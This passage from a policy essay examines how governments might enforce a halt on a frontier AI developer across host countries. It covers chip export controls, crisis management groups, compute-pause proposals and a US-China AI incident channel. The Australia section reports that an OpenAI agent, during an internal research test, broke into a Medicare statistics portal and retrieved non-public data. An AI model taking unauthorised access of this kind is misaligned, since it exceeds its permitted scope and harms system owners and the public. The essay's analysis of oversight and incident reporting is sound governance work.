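The halt could be an opportunity for a rival of A. A host with the weights would have a model that cost billions to develop, and could improve it while the developer was halted. Even a government worried about the model might keep it running for fear that someone else would. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

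But a serious rival is unlikely to host the site. American developers have little reason to store their best weights in China, and Washington would probably try to stop them. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data centre operators in only five of the countries they studied: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A friendly or neutral host is more likely to have a usable copy and to be tempted by it. That host would have more to lose from a quarrel with A than a rival would, and its copy would gradually fall behind if other developers kept working.

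Rivalry may do more damage before a halt than after. If A's government believes its rivals will carry on, it has less reason to halt its own developer at all.

### American control over chips and operators

Many host countries might follow the United States whatever they thought of its evidence. Richardson and colleagues found that, of the investment with an American or Chinese operator, American companies accounted for all of it in 26 countries and Chinese companies for all of it in eight. Until June 2026, American export controls had concentrated on chips and the tools for making them, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The order against Anthropic showed that the US government would also cut off foreign access to a model.

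Washington tightened the chip controls again on 16 November. Exporters now need licences to ship certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The licences are meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through foreign data centres, but they would also give Washington a way to punish a host country that ignored a halt.

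This pressure works slowly if the host already has chips. If a fifth of a site's chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, about half would still work after three years. An order to an American cloud company could work within hours, but only if that company runs the site. Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of projects without an identified American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Repeated pressure would give more countries a reason to build such sites.

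American control would also help only if the United States supported the halt. If another country ordered an American developer to stop worldwide, Washington might tell the company to keep going. American allies would most likely follow a US halt for at least the first few weeks. A halt by almost any other state would probably stop little beyond its own borders unless Washington agreed.

### A late warning to Australia

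Host states can respond sensibly to a danger only if someone tells them about it. Australia's experience in 2026 shows that such warnings can be slow, even between a company and a friendly government.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Documents that the government released in November contain a detailed timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out:

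| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff found the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
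| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he now thought it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

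OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the delay, but the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. Services Australia had rated the breach as low impact and wanted to verify it before telling others. One of its security officials also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Such an agreement can protect an investigation, but in a more serious case it could leave other countries exposed to the same danger.

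OpenAI later alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. It did so by monitoring training in real time and reporting before it fully understood the incident. Australia is considering a law requiring such reports. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

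The breach was minor and no halt order followed, so the case is little evidence of how Australia would treat a developer's property. Australia would also have learned of a public halt from the news, but its officials could still have waited weeks for the evidence they needed to decide whether to join.

### A Crisis Management Group for an AI developer

Governments could plan for a halt in advance through a group modeled on banks' crisis management groups (CMGs). In the example, the members would include A, B and C, and the home country of any cloud company that ran a major site. Each should send the people who would make the decision. Some banks' CMGs lack finance ministries, and the SEC joined Credit Suisse's only after the first run on the bank. For an AI developer, the missing officials might be those responsible for national security.

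Such a group would still leave out many countries. Information Age reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. No planning group could include every country affected on that scale. The members would need a wider list of governments to warn, with a named official and a 24-hour phone number for each.

The group's most useful document would probably be a map of the developer's assets. For each site it would record who owns the chips, which weights are there, who has the decryption keys, who can shut the site down and which public services depend on it. But B could also use the map to see what was worth seizing, and a thief could use it to see where to look. It would be safer to give each host full details of its own sites and only summaries of the others.

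Advance notice is harder to arrange because it also gives people time to copy the model. If A gave B 48 hours' warning, B's hospitals could switch to other software, but someone in B could copy a large model's weights in less than half an hour. A would therefore want head office to lock the foreign copies before A told B. The members could agree in advance that A may do this without warning, provided that it tells every host within an hour and shares its evidence within a day. Hosts would lose time to prepare, but they would know what information they were entitled to receive.

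They could prepare separately for the loss of service. A could approve an older, safer model for essential uses, and C could test twice a year that its hospitals work with that model. The developer would need to be able to recognise those users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies after the June order to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A list of exempt hospitals would be simpler to apply than a nationality check, provided somebody had drawn it up beforehand.

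Compensation could persuade a host that had little to fear from the model to stop it. In the example where B expects to gain 20 from running the model and lose 10 from the danger, a payment of more than 10 would make stopping the better choice. Governments have avoided promising such payments for banks, but a rich AI developer could pay in advance. It could keep a reserve in each host country for refunds, wages and the cost of moving public services to another supplier. B would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses, so the members would need to agree before a crisis on how to calculate them.

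A CMG of this kind would help C most, since C wants to cooperate and mainly needs a working service. It could persuade B if B doubted A's evidence or worried about the cost. But the group's agreement could not stop B from running a model if it already had the weights, chips and credentials.

### Proposals for an enforced pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent very large training runs, meant to work even if a host refused to cooperate. It would combine chips with built-in limits, a global register that tracks them, and legal controls on their production and export. Governments would set the rules, block violations where possible, and send auditors to find the rest, much as tax authorities withhold some tax from wages and check the accounts later.

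The paper measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are individual calculations. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible starting limit for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a measure of a large cluster. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training limit in

10²⁵ / 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. Real clusters run below full speed, but inspectors who visited once a month would be far too late. This is why the proposal depends on chips that stop automatically.

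Any fixed limit on training compute also weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do.

The proposal would address a weakness in the three-country example. B could not restart training on 25 per cent of the compute if its chips were built not to exceed the limit. The paper also includes hardware that restricts which models can be deployed, for the separate problem of running an existing model. But these controls would have to be in the chips before the halt, and B would have to accept that foreigners could limit equipment in its territory.

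The technology is also far from ready. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of what a cluster has trained, are the least developed. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the meters would take at least five and a half years to develop and deploy. He argues that they need not be impossible to break, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with them. International nuclear inspectors work this way. Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than preventing it, but it relies on other states being willing to punish a cheat.

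A treaty would also have to settle who bears the cost of idle chips. Governments have been reluctant to agree on this for failed banks, and the sums here could be larger. President Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). An enforced global pause is therefore unlikely for now, although a serious disaster could change that.

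### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to something much more modest. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

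China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions halting a developer.

The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's.

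Triolo also thought that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on information it does not have. On that view, OpenAI's 83 days of silence would have delayed the information even if the channel had been run perfectly.

The channel had made little visible progress by late November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

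Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). There was no public sign that the channel had started operating.

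If it does start, it could carry A's warning and evidence to a rival that no CMG would include. That might change the rival's mind about a model that threatened both countries. But it would give neither government any power over the other's chips, and a government that wanted to keep a halted model running could still do so despite the warning.
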